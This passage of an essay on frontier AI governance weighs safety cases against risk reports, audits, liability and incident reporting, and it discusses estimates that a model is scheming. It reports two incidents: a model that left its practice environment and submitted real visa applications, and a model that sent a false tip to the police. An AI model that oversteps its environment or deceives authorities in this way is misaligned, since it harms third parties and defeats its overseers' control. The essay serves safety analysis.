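2. It would also have to show that the model is not scheming. Even if the experiments turned out very favourably, which he thinks is about 15% likely, he would still put the chance of scheming at around 3%.
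3. Getting from 3% to 0.25% would require a further reduction of about thirteenfold. Safeguards around the model could provide some of this, but he sees perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction would be infeasible at a bearable cost.
4. A breakthrough in understanding models' internal workings could close the gap, but he thinks one is very unlikely in that time.
5. Earlier AI systems could speed up safety research. On his optimistic estimate they would add about six years' worth of work, but five of those years would come from systems that themselves need a high-assurance case.

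These numbers are one researcher's judgements, and Greenblatt says that estimates of scheming depend heavily on a person's starting assumptions. Still, someone four times as optimistic would put the chance of scheming at 0.75% after the favourable experiments, which is three times his limit. He also distinguishes being safe from being able to show it. A company's system might have an 80% chance of being safe, with no way for the company to tell whether it is.

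Greenblatt argued that competition would lead companies to proceed anyway. The missing work would take years, and a company that waited while its rivals continued would lose its place at the frontier. A company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can also argue that it does more good by continuing, since it can use its own AI to reduce the risks that others create. Greenblatt accepted this argument for companies that really are more responsible, but expected the leaders of the others to find it just as convincing. He thought companies would probably continue even if they believed they were imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe each year, though some might stop if their leaders put the risk above 50%. He did not expect governments to act strongly enough in time.

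Events in 2026 partly support him. Anthropic used similar reasoning about less careful competitors when it gave up its unilateral promise. OpenAI's pauses lasted about two weeks at most, far short of the years he has in mind. Anthropic's pause in releasing advanced models is better evidence against his prediction, but it began only on 30 November and does not stop development. His view of the politics looks more dated. He saw companies showing little public interest in slowing down, but Anthropic's chief executive has since outlined a law that would limit the speed of development. A law that bound every competitor would remove much of the penalty for waiting.

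### Planning for companies that will not wait

Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, thinks safety researchers spend too much time on scenarios in which companies accept costly and inconvenient precautions. In *Ten people on the inside*, he describes a "safety case" regime, in which a developer aims for less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in the first year, and less than 5% if they try hard to get past its safeguards. He expects many developers to be too rushed to meet that standard.

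His title refers to a company that mostly ignores the risk of misalignment but employs ten people who take it seriously. They have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and very little influence, so any safeguard they propose must use few resources and not get in their colleagues' way. They could monitor how staff use the models, gather evidence of danger, and adopt methods that outsiders have developed. Commenters doubted they would get as much as 3%, and one thought almost every useful safeguard would disrupt other people's work. The ten employees could not make the company wait for a safety case, but they might find evidence alarming enough to change their colleagues' minds.

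Greenblatt draws a similar conclusion about which tests are worth developing. Some tests are useful only if the result is good, because it can then support an argument for safety. If a bad result would not stop the company, he would rather have tests that produce clear evidence of danger, which outsiders could act on.

Clymer also prefers risk reports in the near term, despite valuing safety cases. Risk reports take less work and restrict development less, so he thinks governments are more likely to require them. He would avoid the term "safety case" in American politics, where people associate it with slow European regulation. He gave these views in a small survey. Another expert, who remained anonymous, answered that developers should have to argue that a potentially unsafe system is safe enough before they release it. The rest of the survey drew on published work, so it shows that specialists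 disagree but not how many take each side.

### Choosing among the alternatives

The table compares seven alternatives. Some could replace a safety case under certain conditions, while others supply evidence for a safety case or make it binding.

| Alternative | What it requires | Who judges | How it can fail | Relation to a safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report | Evidence for and against serious risk | Outside reviewers and the public | The company goes ahead despite the report | Replaces it for disclosure; can include one |
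| Specific rules | Named tests and safeguards | Inspectors | A company complies and its model is still dangerous | Replace it for well-understood risks |
| Independent audit | Access for outsiders to check stated claims | Auditors | Nobody checks what the company did not claim | Supplies evidence |
| Licensing | Permission before a company proceeds | Regulator | The regulator accepts a weak argument | Makes it binding |
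| Liability and insurance | Payment for harm | Courts and insurers | The harm exceeds what anyone can pay | Give companies a reason to write a good one |
| Incident reporting and investigation | Prompt reports and preserved records | Investigators | The first incident is a catastrophe | Supply evidence |
| Control-based hazard analysis | Limits on the system's behaviour and ways to enforce them | Engineers and reviewers | The analysts leave out part of the system | Supplies evidence; could replace it as part of a proven process |

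Greenblatt proposes a risk report that compiles all the significant evidence about catastrophic risk at a company, whether or not it is reassuring. The report would cover incidents, interviews with staff, whether the company kept its commitments, and the risks it cannot rule out. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review the report and say publicly whether the company had withheld anything important. Ideally, such outsiders would also write the report.

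Greenblatt considers the objection that this takes the burden of proof off developers. When evidence is scarce, "the company cannot show that this is safe" sounds like a reason to stop, but "there is no compelling evidence of risk" sounds like permission to continue. He agrees that the burden should be on developers, but replies that emphasising safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their faults would not be enough to make anyone act. He still wants developers to admit when they can no longer make a convincing argument for safety, and suggests that a risk report could include an attempted safety case along with criticism of it. That seems better than either document alone, because the report would contain the unfavourable evidence and readers could see where the argument for safety fails.

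*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's first risk report, shows that a report cannot replace a test for release, because the 104-page report informs the release decision but does not force one. The commentary also finds that the report omits some risks, and proposes a "Risks Not Considered" section in which the company would explain each omission. A risk report therefore needs a completeness claim as much as a safety case does.

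Specific rules can replace a safety case where regulators already know what works, as Buhl and colleagues accept for well-understood risks. Leveson's favourite example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record and does not use safety cases. Wilkinson replies that one organisation runs those submarines, which come in only a few classes, whereas offshore platforms vary widely and have many operators. Frontier AI has fewer developers than the offshore industry has operators, but its designs change far faster than a submarine's, so one process is unlikely to suit it for long.

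Leveson's *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* recommends enforcing limits on how the whole system behaves instead of concentrating on the reliability of its parts. For a coding agent, one limit might be that it never changes its own permissions. Engineers would then look for ways enforcement could fail, as Carlucci and colleagues did in their process analysis. A developer can start this analysis before training a model and change the design in response, which avoids the problem of arguing for safety afterwards. Someone still has to decide whether the limits are adequate and whether the evidence shows that they hold, and for a new kind of system, that person needs something very like a safety case.

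Audits and licensing need a standard to apply. The security company Trail of Bits told the US government that without legal standards or enforceable risk limits, AI accountability practices could do little more than assess claims that a developer had already specified. A safety case gives an auditor many more such claims than a vague policy does. Licensing also lets a regulator refuse permission, and a safety case can provide grounds for refusing, as safety cases do for offshore platforms in Britain and Australia.

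Liability gives a company a reason to be careful but lets it decide how. This works best for harms that the company can pay for. If a company has $100 billion and causes $1 trillion of damage, it bears at most a tenth of the cost, and compensation would be useless after an existential catastrophe. Insurance spreads the cost and lets insurers demand better safeguards, but insurers cannot set sensible prices without data on how often things go wrong.

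### Learning from incidents

Incident reports can provide some of that data. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also lists finding new risks and testing safeguards among their uses. Its definition of an incident covers both events that cause harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Including near misses greatly increases the evidence. If safeguards stop 49 of every 50 dangerous actions, a system that records only harm collects one report instead of 50.

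*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, so the harm was slight, but the incident undermines any safety case that assumes a model will stay in its practice environment.

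Current reporting rules would miss many such events. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, uses the break-in at Hugging Face as its main example. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons routinely with one another. The public has heard about recent incidents mainly because companies, government testers or independent researchers chose to disclose them.

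Kara recommends that governments:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of the most serious events;
- specify which records developers must keep, and make it easier to trace an action to the agent that took it;
- make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry;
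- try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

In October, three US federal agencies published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It covers near misses, as well as cases where an agent takes significant actions without being instructed to and compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also ask developers to keep records that are hard to alter and to find the cause of an incident before restarting a system. The guidance addresses several of the gaps Kara identified, but it is voluntary.

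Reporting also depends on the company noticing the incident. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have prevented most of that delay, so developers also need to show how quickly their monitoring finds problems.

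The most useful reports carry the greatest legal risk for a company. As Hoefer points out, a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time helps others prevent the next incident but could also help someone suing the company. Kara's proposed protection would reduce the legal risk of candour, but if it were too broad, it would weaken the liability that gives companies a reason to be careful. One compromise would bar courts from using the report itself against the company but let them use the underlying records. The same protection could cover the list of unresolved defeaters in a safety case, which a company's lawyers may otherwise want to keep short.
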